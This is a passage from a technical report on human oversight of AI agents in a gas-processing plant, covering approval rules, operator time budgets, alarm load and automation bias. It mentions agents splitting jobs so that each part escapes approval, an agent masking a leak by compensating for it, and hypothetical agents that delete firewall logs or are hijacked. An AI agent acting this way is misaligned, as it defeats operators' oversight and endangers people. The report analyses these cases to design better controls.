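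Maintenance orders vary too much for a single review rule. An order to grease a fan bearing can wait for a weekly batch review, but an order to isolate a pump can't. Sorting orders by cost would be a mistake, because an agent could, even without intending to deceive, split a large job into several cheap orders that each escape approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in August, after an incident, that agents may find shortcuts that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user wanted. Grouping orders by the equipment they affect makes it harder to avoid approval by splitting a job.

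An approval should also expire. One of IMDA's case studies covers a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent whose permission to edit files lasts for only one session. In the gas plant, an approval could lapse at the end of the shift or as soon as the incoming gas changes.

### How the rule compares with official advice

| Source | What decides whether a person must approve |
|---|---|
| IMDA | High stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves |
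| Bengio and colleagues | Risk, reversibility and sensitivity |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Potential impact, likelihood and reversibility |
| The rule above | Severity, reversibility, novelty and time available |

All of them include reversibility and some measure of harm. IMDA's "outlier or atypical behaviour" is close to novelty, but its examples are of the agent's own actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as usual. In the gas plant accident, the agent made an ordinary cut when the gas was unusual, so checking only the agent's behaviour would have missed the problem.

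In a hazardous plant, operators should be able to use IMDA's user-defined limits to require extra approvals but not to waive any, because the risk extends to people who never agreed to it.

None of the three documents lists available time as a criterion, which is reasonable given their main subject. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the joint guidance primarily concerns language-model agents. It discusses bringing them into IT environments, where a request to delete a database can usually wait a few days. The guidance's advice that agents should stop and escalate when uncertain also suits IT environments better than a running column. For a control agent, stopping has to mean handing over to the fallback controller and alerting the operator.

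In its guidance for plants, CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety concerns and latency. But if a plant took this to mean that operators must approve every change in steam flow, they might have little time for anything else.

### The time budget

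An alarm is a familiar kind of intervention point, and the rules for alarms apply to agents with little change. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response, and should sound early enough for operators to carry it out before the situation escalates. In symbols, the human layer works only if

*t*ₐ + *t*ₒ + *t*ₚ ≤ *T*

where *t*ₐ is the time from the fault to the alarm, *t*ₒ is the time the operator needs to notice, diagnose and act, *t*ₚ is the time the process needs to respond, and *T* is the process safety time.

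Suppose the pipe that carries amine to the absorber starts to leak. The absorber loses another 1 percent of its normal amine flow every minute, and an alarm sounds when the flow is 3 percent down. If no person or system intervenes, toxic gas reaches the pipeline 20 minutes after the leak starts. All figures in this example are invented.

Now suppose the agent had been running circulation 1 percent below baseline when the leak began. It is allowed to go up to 5 percent above baseline, so it can add 6 percentage points. It adds them at the same rate as the loss, which keeps the flow to the absorber steady for six minutes while the leak continues unchanged. The flow begins to fall only when the agent reaches its limit, and the alarm sounds three minutes later.

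| Step | Without the agent's compensation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault to alarm | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Operator notices, diagnoses and acts | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Process responds | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 17 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Margin within 20 minutes | 3 minutes | −3 minutes |

The operator is equally competent in both cases, but in the second has only seven minutes for a job that takes ten. The plant can no longer rely on a human response to this fault and depends on its safety system. The alarm has to sound within 20 − 10 − 4 = 6 minutes, so the agent can hide the fault for at most three minutes without leaving the operator too little time to respond.

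Conventional controllers can hide faults in the same way, but an agent that coordinates several flows may have more ways to do it. The remedy is to monitor the agent's adjustments as well as their results. An alert set to sound when the agent has added 2 percentage points of circulation without any change in the incoming gas would do so after two minutes, reducing the total to 16 minutes. A level sensor on the amine tank, the kind of alternative sensor CISA recommends, would also reveal the loss. Tighter limits would shorten the delay too, but they would restrict the agent when it has a good reason to use more amine.

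The ten-minute operator response time is an assumption until someone measures it. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* recommends dividing the response to a high-priority alarm into detection, diagnosis, planning and action, and comparing these with the time available. Diagnosis may take longer with an agent, because the operator sees the effects of the leak mixed with those of the agent's corrections. In the example log, the alarm came eight minutes before the trip, so an operator who needed ten could not have prevented the trip.

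Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm becomes a "highly managed alarm" if the plant counts the operator's response to it in its risk calculation. It then has extra requirements, which can include documentation, training, maintenance and testing. The safety function includes the sensor, the alarm and the equipment that carries out the operator's response, so a stuck valve makes it fail even if the operator reacts perfectly.

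### The approval load

Requests for approval take time from the same operators who answer alarms. If the agent makes 240 proposals in a 12-hour shift and each takes two minutes to judge, reviewing them all takes eight hours. If the proposals arrive at random and the operator does nothing else, each one also waits about two minutes on average before review. Requiring approval for only the 12 most consequential proposals reduces the review time to 24 minutes.

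The other 228 proposals still need some control, through supervision by exception or batch review. The 12 should result from applying the rule, with no quota. If the rule selects 100, the agent has too much authority for the number of people on shift, and the plant should narrow what the agent may do or add staff. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft has argued for a similar approach, in which only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to a human reviewer. They also report that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue, the habit of confirming requests without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability.

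Alarm standards give a rough idea of how many interruptions an operator can handle. The main industry guide is the fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the guide's targets as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the automation supplier Emerson, says EEMUA's guide and two alarm standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, set the long-term maximum an operator can manage at 12 alarms an hour. These descriptions may predate the current edition, so a plant should check the figures before designing to them.

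| Interruptions in a 12-hour shift | Number |
|---|---|
| EEMUA's target for alarms | 72 |
| Maximum manageable alarms | 144 |
| All of the agent's proposals | 240 |
| Only the most consequential proposals | 12 |

Even without any alarms, the 240 proposals exceed the maximum. Twelve proposals would fit comfortably in a control room that meets the target, since 72 alarms and 12 proposals make 84 interruptions.

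Many control rooms have not met EEMUA's target of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in the refining and petrochemical industries. In normal operation, about a third met the target, about another quarter had one to two alarms every ten minutes, and roughly four in ten had more. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reported an average of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas. Esso investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101. Operators at a plant in anything like that condition have no spare attention for an agent's requests, so the plant should reduce its alarms first.

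The comparison is imperfect because an approval request may be less urgent than an alarm but can take longer to judge. The limits also come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write the standards, as Emerson notes, so they don't measure human capacity precisely.

Too many approval requests can make a plant less safe than it would be with none. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* notes that some plants assume unrealistic operator reliability even though their alarm rates exceed the manageable maximum. In the earlier risk calculation, the operator missed one alarm in ten, and toxic gas entered the pipeline 0.0001 times a year. If approvals kept the operator so busy that half of the alarms went unanswered, gas would enter the pipeline 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, five times as often.

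Averages also hide peaks such as alarm floods. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* defines a flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and treats it as over when the rate drops below five. An agent is likely to make more proposals during a flood, because the disturbance that sets off the alarms also changes its inputs. The plant can set the agent to stop sending requests, and the fallback controller to take over its flows, once more than ten alarms sound in ten minutes. When the rate has fallen below five, the operator can decide whether the agent should resume.

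## Whether human oversight works: evidence from control rooms and software agents

Every intervention point depends on the person there catching enough of the agent's errors, in time, to justify relying on that person, and this can be tested. In the risk calculation for the gas-sweetening unit, "enough" meant responding correctly to nine alarms out of ten. To catch an error, a person has to notice that something is wrong, trust their own judgement over the agent's, and know what to do instead. A direct test would give experienced operators an agent that is sometimes wrong, without telling them when, and count how often they stop it. A recent series of papers on a simulated chemical plant ran an easier test of whether people do better with good advice than without it.

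### The formaldehyde experiment

In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator had three screens and 80 alarms. The volunteers, whose average age was 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Polytechnic University of Turin, with some doctoral candidates and professors. Each watched a five-minute video and then had 30 to 45 minutes of training. The results apply to well-educated novices, who may behave quite differently from people with ten years on shift.

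The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23. Group 1 had paper procedures and a list of alarms that were all white. Group 2 had alarms coloured by priority. Group 3 also had its procedures on a screen. Group 4 had everything group 3 had, plus advice from an AI system. The system combined reinforcement learning with an influence diagram, an expert-drawn map of how causes, decisions and outcomes depend on each other. It detected the fault early, warned of the consequences and listed a shortened set of steps. Participants had to make every change themselves, and they could ignore the advice and use the ordinary procedures.

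Everyone worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In scenario 1, an automatic pressure controller on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand while a pump keeps drawing methanol out. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a slow-starting backup and regulate the pump in the meantime to hold the pressure.

Scenario 3 is much harder. A temperature controller fails in the heat-recovery section, alarms flood the screen, and the reactor may overheat. Nobody can repair the fault from the control room, so the operator has to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes while a colleague fixes it on site. Because all participants did the scenarios in the same order, the effect of difficulty is mixed with the effects of practice and tiredness.

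### Faster responses, but not clearly fewer errors

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared each group with the next, using data from 87 of the participants. Only alarm prioritisation made a significant difference to errors. In scenario 3, group 2 made fewer errors than group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Even this result needs repeating, because it was one of nine comparisons of error rates, three in each scenario. If none of the tools had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

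AI advice made people much faster in the first two scenarios. Group 4, which had the advice, reacted and restored the pressure sooner than group 3, which had on-screen procedures, and fewer alarms sounded. In scenario 2 the consequences for the plant were also less severe (p = 0.004). But the error rate did not differ significantly in any scenario, and in scenario 3 the AI group no longer reacted significantly faster. With about 21 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, so the AI may have had a small undetected effect on accuracy, for better or worse.

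Amazu and her co-authors also fitted two statistical models to the data and used them to estimate how likely each group was to succeed.

| Group | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3, Bayesian network | Scenario 3, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsorted alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| 2: prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| 3: prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% | 43% |
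| 4: as group 3, with AI advice | 98% | 91% | 31% | 45% |

The first three columns of figures come from the Bayesian network, which represents how the measured variables depend on one another. In the hardest scenario, paper procedures with prioritised alarms rank first in the network's estimates, while AI advice ranks first in the logistic regression's. This may be because the regression has a single coefficient for the group number. Its estimates therefore tend to rise or fall steadily from group 1 to group 4, whether or not the results did, and it has difficulty representing a tool that helps and a later one that hurts. The Bayesian estimates are probably closer to what happened, but they are based on the same small groups.

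Neither model's estimate is close to the 10 percent operator failure rate usually assumed in alarm design. By the Bayesian estimates, 48 to 78 percent of participants failed in scenario 3. Trained operators should do better, but plants that rely on them during an alarm flood need to measure how much better.

### Lower workload and lower awareness

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 participants who had AI advice with 20 who did not. Adjusted for each person's baseline, pupils were about 5 to 9 percent smaller in the AI group (p = 0.0029). Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers concluded that the advice reduced cognitive load. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

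*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports a less reassuring comparison of 47 participants working with or without AI advice. Those with the advice worked faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported a lower workload. But they scored lower on average on both measures of situation awareness, and the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The abstract and conclusion state that awareness rose with the AI, but the detailed results and discussion state that it fell.

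Part of the fall may come from how the researchers measured awareness. For one of the two measures, they questioned participants during each run and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group got some different questions, such as what the AI's suggestion was about. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that this group was also questioned straight after particular actions rather than at fixed times. The AI group also scored lower on the other measure, a standard questionnaire that participants filled in after each scenario, so the questioning probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

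Given these scores, the smaller pupils may mean either that the advice freed the operators' attention for other things or that they paid less attention. Eye-tracking maps from the critical alarm in scenario 2 show that the AI group looked mainly at the suggestion and the control they had to adjust, and less at the procedure. This is efficient when the suggestion is right. All of these papers draw on one experiment, so their agreement on speed and workload is not independent confirmation.

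### How participants used the advice

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) collects observers' notes on the experiment, which show that participants did not automatically follow the AI. Several did not notice its suggestion at first. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a full procedure. When the AI and the procedures seemed to conflict, participants tended to abandon the AI.

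Others followed it but skipped crucial steps and failed to fix the problem. Participants also often forgot to press the button that recorded their acceptance of a suggestion. In a plant, the log would then not show whether a person had agreed to an action, which an investigator would need to know.

During the alarm flood in scenario 3, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but they all kept responding to the other alarms. This suggests that plants may not be able to rely on telling operators to ignore most alarms in an emergency. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

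Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended values as optimal, counted any departure from them as the participant's error, and planted no wrong recommendations. People who stayed closer to the recommendations recovered the plant faster, as one would expect when the recommendations are good. If the AI had been faulty, following it that closely would have been a mistake. The experiment therefore provides evidence about AI as an assistant, but almost none about whether people can catch its errors.

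### Predicting when an operator will fail

If an operator's failure is predictable, a plant could send help before it happens. Amazu and colleagues used a Bayesian network to predict errors from data that a control system already records. The network classified 89.5 percent of runs correctly. It identified 78 percent of the runs that ended in error, and 84 percent of its error predictions were right.

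The number of alarms was the most informative variable, followed by the scenario. The speed of the operator's first reaction was not informative. When the researchers added questionnaire results to the regression, low awareness and high workload both predicted errors, and the number of alarms dropped out of the model.

These figures overstate how well the method works as an early warning. The alarm count covers the whole run, and operators' mistakes cause more alarms, so the method is partly detecting failures that have already begun. Abbas and colleagues used a model that updates every second and report 95.8 percent accuracy in the alarm flood, with some failures detectable well in advance. This is closer to what a control room needs, but the result covers only one scenario in one simulated plant. A shift supervisor could use such a signal to send a second person or pause an agent's requests,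 but using it to rank operators would give them a reason to hide their difficulties.

### Automation bias and complacency

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to wrong automated advice, mostly in aviation and medicine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. A person may miss a problem because the automation did not flag it (an omission error), or do something wrong because the automation recommended it (a commission error). Complacency is a closely related failure in which people check a system less because it has worked well so far.

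Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured two kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, although the other instruments contradicted it and they had learned that those instruments were fully reliable.

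An agent's reliability can make operators less likely to notice its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while automation managed the engines. They detected about 82 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33 percent when its reliability was constant. This complacency largely disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task. It is therefore partly a sensible way to allocate attention, since people with several tasks, such as control-room operators supervising a good agent, will look least at the task that never seems to need them.

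Rare errors are also easier to miss. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Suppose the gas-sweetening agent submits 12 proposals a shift for approval and one in 500 is dangerous. An operator would then see a dangerous proposal about once in 42 shifts, or roughly every three months at 15 shifts a month.

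Experienced people are also misled by wrong AI advice, though less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the rating was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. It is hard to say whether plant operators would do better. A radiologist reading a still image has more time than an operator in an alarm flood, but has no trend charts or second analyser to check against. A similar test with experienced plant operators would be more informative than all of this evidence from other fields.

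The damage from wrong advice can cancel the benefit of right advice. If *r* is the share of events in which the AI is right, *a* the success rate with right advice, *b* the success rate with wrong advice and *u* the rate without any advice, the AI helps only if

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b* > *u*

In scenario 2 of the formaldehyde experiment, the Bayesian estimates are *a* = 0.91 and, with on-screen procedures as the alternative, *u* = 0.86. If *b*, the success rate with wrong advice, were 40 percent (an invented figure), the AI would have to be right in at least 90 percent of such events to be worth having. If *b* were 70 percent, 76 percent would be enough. A plant can therefore gain as much from making its operators better at rejecting bad advice as from improving the AI, and it can't know whether its AI is accurate enough until somebody measures *b*.

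### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make the human job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Operators take over in abnormal conditions, when the process is hardest to control.

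Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare operators to step in. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to diagnose faults, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge pointed out that an automated plant's first operators may cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will not have that background. She also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the people supervising it will struggle to judge whether a given decision is right. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

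Later measurements support much of this. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that a gas plant operator who hasn't run the unit for a year may still move the valves correctly but be slow to work out why hydrogen sulphide is rising.

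Skill may also fade quickly. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. But a drop of about a fifth within months is large enough that plants should look for the same effect. They could also use the monthly practice shift on the fallback controller to check whether operators are slowing down.

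### What users of software agents approve

Software agents provide much more data, because companies can record every approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each action in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

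The same experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. So they were still supervising, but had moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop"). Anthropic regards this as a reasonable way to oversee an agent, and it may well be for a programmer who can read the code and knows what to look for. But the counts don't show how many bad actions went unnoticed, and people also interrupt for reasons other than errors, such as when the agent is slow or they have changed their minds.

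Individual approvals look weaker. The following month, in a post about an automatic approval mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission requests and gave approval fatigue as a reason for building the mode. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who has just approved 50 routine commands will have trouble spotting a dangerous one, for the same reason that people miss rare targets in images.

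These results apply only partly to plants. Programmers choose the task and usually watch it because they want the result, whereas a control-room operator inherits an agent that somebody else installed. A programmer can normally run tests and restore the previous version of a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it examined on its public programming interface appeared irreversible. Stopping a control agent also means handing over control of a hazardous process that is still running, which is not the case with a coding agent. The drift towards fewer approvals probably applies in plants too, since it depends on repetition and trust. The habit of interrupting may not, because an operator with six other units to watch gets far less practice at reading what one agent is doing.

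In the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is useful, but a plant shouldn't count it as human oversight, because an agent that doesn't recognise a drifting sensor has no reason to ask about it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, uses this kind of evidence to criticize rules that require human oversight of algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 of these policies, in areas such as criminal justice and public benefits. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly.

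He also argues that a rule that doesn't work can be worse than no rule. Requiring a human in the loop makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so an agency adopts an algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject or repair. The rule also moves responsibility from the people who chose the system to the employee who uses it, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The same thing can happen in a hazard review. Suppose a company accepts at most one toxic release in 10,000 years from the gas-sweetening unit. Without the operator, the earlier risk calculation gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 releases a year, ten times too many. Somebody then adds a line stating that the operator will respond to the alarm, and credits that response with a tenfold reduction. The design now meets the target, although nothing in the plant has changed. If the operator misses four alarms in ten, the true figure is 0.0004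 releases a year, and the credit has led the reviewers to overlook the need for better equipment.

Green's cases differ from plants in ways that weaken the first part of his argument. A judge who overrules a risk score may never learn whether the decision was right, whereas plant instruments show within minutes whether hydrogen sulphide is rising. The operator can also respond to the process directly as well as evaluate the agent, and independent equipment can still prevent harm if the operator misses an error. Even an operator who catches only 60 percent of dangerous errors prevents more than half of the harm that would otherwise reach the next layer of protection, so removing that person because they don't catch 90 percent would make the plant less safe.

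The argument about legitimacy is harder to answer because it concerns what engineers and managers do once they believe someone is watching. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would review that case before adoption. For a plant, this supports the rule from Bridges and colleagues that human responses need testing before they count in the risk calculation.

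The obvious way to test oversight is to seed errors for people to catch. Airport security has long done something similar, inserting fake weapon images into X-ray scans of real bags and then telling screeners whether they spotted them. This measures performance and makes targets less rare, which should help people keep looking. In a plant, the tests have to take place under a realistic load, because participants in the formaldehyde study did well in quiet scenarios and badly in the alarm flood.

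The credit should then be based on the results. Suppose a crew catches 34 of 40 seeded errors, a miss rate of 15 percent. With so few tests, the true rate could be as high as 27 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence limit). A cautious analyst would enter 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the estimate for the gas-sweetening unit would be 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003 releases a year. That is still three times the company's target, so the company would have to add equipment or give the agent less authority.

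## Combining the controls and deciding when to extend an agent's authority

If a company reduces an agent's authority because the crew missed too many seeded errors, it needs a way to decide when it can safely restore or extend that authority. The decision draws on all four controls, and each control can fail if another is missing.

### How the controls depend on one another

The drift chart is useful only if three other controls are in place. If it raises an alert at 02:00, an engineer needs the agent's log to find out whether the cause is the agent or an analyser. If it is the agent, someone on shift must have the authority to disable it, and the fallback controller must be ready to take over.

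A person who can intervene but lacks usable information has to guess, like the Boeing pilots who could not see when MCAS was active. Auditors without authority can identify problems but cannot make anyone fix them, as at Buncefield, where the depot appears to have done little about the auditors' comments.

A named owner can't correct agents' errors without records of what the agents did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which several agents together approve an incorrect payment. Each agent makes part of the decision and keeps its own fragment of the log, so nobody can work out where the error began. The same could happen in a plant where one agent diagnoses a fault, another orders the part and a third books the technician. If the technician repairs the wrong pump, the maintenance manager has to answer for it but may not know which agent to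 fix.

The usefulness of records also depends on limiting the agent's access. In another of the agencies' scenarios, someone outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write anywhere on the system, so it does both, destroying the evidence. In a third, an intruder takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then approves payments under the agent's identity. The logs are complete, but every entry looks legitimate, which delays detection.

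Given these dependencies, logs that the agent cannot alter, a named owner and a tested way to disable the agent should be in place before it does anything that needs supervision.

### What the published frameworks require

The table compares three sets of official guidance and one academic proposal.

| | CISA and partners, December 2025 | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | IMDA, version 1.5, updated June 2026 | Cheng and colleagues, 2026 |
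|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI in operational technology | Language-model agents in IT systems | Agents built on generative models | Agents in company software |
| Transparency | Log inputs and outputs; suppliers disclose AI features | Log all exchanges between agents; agents cannot write to the logs | Tell users what the agent may do; keep logs of failures that nobody can delete | Record states, actions, decisions and human involvement |
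| Accountability | Commitment from senior leaders; defined roles for every party | Policies that name who owns the risk and who is legally accountable | Duties divided inside and outside the organisation | Records that attribute each decision to a person or an agent |
| Monitoring, audit and disabling | Regular audits; thresholds for returning to control without AI | Independent monitors that check one another; automatic cuts in permissions; rollback | A set response to each type of alert, up to termination; regular audits | Continuous monitoring, with fallback and rollback |
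| Intervention points | Limited active control without a person in the loop | Approval before any high-impact action | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible steps; checks that approval still works | Approval of high-risk actions, with less oversight as the agent proves reliable |
| Legal force | None | None | None | None |
| Evidence offered | Industry contributions; an invented business case | Invented scenarios | Feedback from over 60 companies; case studies from office and software work | An invented email agent |

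The frameworks agree on most of this, but none reports measurements from a hazardous plant, so their agreement is based on opinion. CISA adds that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for IT systems, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

The May guidance is not legally binding, but it could still affect companies. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the guidance may influence regulators and shape industry standards. After an accident, a company that had ignored it might find it harder to argue that it took all reasonable precautions.

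### Whether an agent may act on equipment without approval

The frameworks differ most on whether an agent may act without someone approving each action. The May guidance, which is the strictest, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Taken literally, this would rule out the gas-sweetening agent, whose only purpose is to save energy in a unit that handles toxic gas. But the guidance mainly concerns language-model agents, and it refers readers to CISA's document for governance in plants.

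CISA would limit active control without a person in the loop, partly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, but it does not forbid such control.

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale and notes that agents act too fast for people to catch every unauthorised action in time. Cheng and colleagues propose reducing human involvement in stages as an agent proves reliable. The control agents at Yokkaichi and Fadhili already act without approval of each move.

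CISA is concerned that an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements, while Sharma and Pursiainen are concerned that people respond too slowly. A fast conventional controller could address both concerns without an agent.

The disagreement narrows if people approve an agent's limits instead of each action. Approving only the limits is reasonable for a control agent if engineers have shown that every permitted setting is safe. It is harder to justify for a language-model agent, because nobody can test every work order it might write. The stricter view is therefore more convincing for language-model agents whose actions affect equipment.

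A company can also give the same agent different authority for different tasks. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and an auditor samples them every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The case study contains no error rates, so it does not show how well this division of work performs.

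In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the British, US and Canadian nuclear regulators also favour a graded approach. They advise developers to consider the consequences of a failure together with how autonomous the AI is. A tool that searches maintenance records would then need much less scrutiny than one that adjusts reactor cooling. The paper builds on existing nuclear engineering practice and covers human factors, system design, lifetime management and the safety case. It sets out principles and does not license any particular system.

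### A safety case for the gas-sweetening agent

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller, checkable claims, and gives evidence for each. A good one also lists defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or its evidence worthless.

The figures in this example are all invented. The company has installed a better safety system in response to the crew's test results, and the new system fails only one time in a thousand. The main claim is that SWEET-01, running model version 3.2 within its current operating limits, will let toxic gas into the pipeline no more than once in 10,000 years.

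| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At any flows within the limits, the treated gas stays below the alarm as long as the incoming gas has no more than 8 percent hydrogen sulphide | Process calculations; a supervised test at the lowest permitted flows | Degraded amine or fouled equipment, so that the same flows remove less |
| Gas above 8 percent arrives at most once in ten years | Thirty years of samples, none above 8 percent | A new gas field; rich gas that passed between two samples |
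| The agent cannot exceed its limits | Engineers send forbidden requests, and the basic control system rejects them | A second route to the valves, such as permission to change the baseline |
| The fallback controller can take over from any state the agent produces | Test handovers, including from the lowest flows | A handover that fails or comes too late |
| The safety system fails at most one time in a thousand | Reliability calculations and regular tests | A fault shared with the basic control system, such as the same mislabelled test gas |
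| The plant will notice if any of this stops being true | Drift chart, inspections and blocked remote updates | Alerts that nobody has the authority to act on |

The first sub-claim holds for any permitted flows, so the case doesn't depend on the agent choosing well. Nobody has thirty years of records about the agent, but the case instead needs thirty years of records about the gas, which an old plant may have.

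If rich gas arrives 0.1 times a year, we expect 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 releases a year, which just meets the target. But the total must also include failures of the operating limits. If these add another 0.1 events a year, the total rises to 0.0002, twice the target. Counting the operator as a safeguard, with the cautious miss rate of 0.3 from the seeded tests, reduces the total to 0.00006, which is below the target.

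Someone trying to defeat this case might notice that the engineers tested only steady flows. An agent that swung steam between its upper and lower limits every few minutes could upset the regenerator even though each setting was permitted. The learned controller in the industrial energy trial similarly kept switching storage between charging and discharging. The plant therefore needs to limit how fast the agent may change each flow and to test repeated changes.

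The main danger of a safety case is that the people writing it may look only for evidence that the system is safe. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work. A plant can reduce this danger by asking someone outside the project to write the last column of the table, and by refusing approval while any defeater is unanswered.

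### What a clean record proves

A record of safe operation, which people often propose as a basis for giving an agent more authority, is useful but supports much weaker claims than most people expect.

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* an hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

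e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely.

| Operation without a dangerous failure | Rate it supports, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 840 hours, the length of the Yokkaichi trial | Fewer than about 31 a year |
| 1 year | Fewer than 3 a year |
| 30,000 hours (3.4 years) | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 30 years | Fewer than 1 in ten years |
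| 300,000 hours (34 years) | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours, the best HSE accepts for an ordinary control system |

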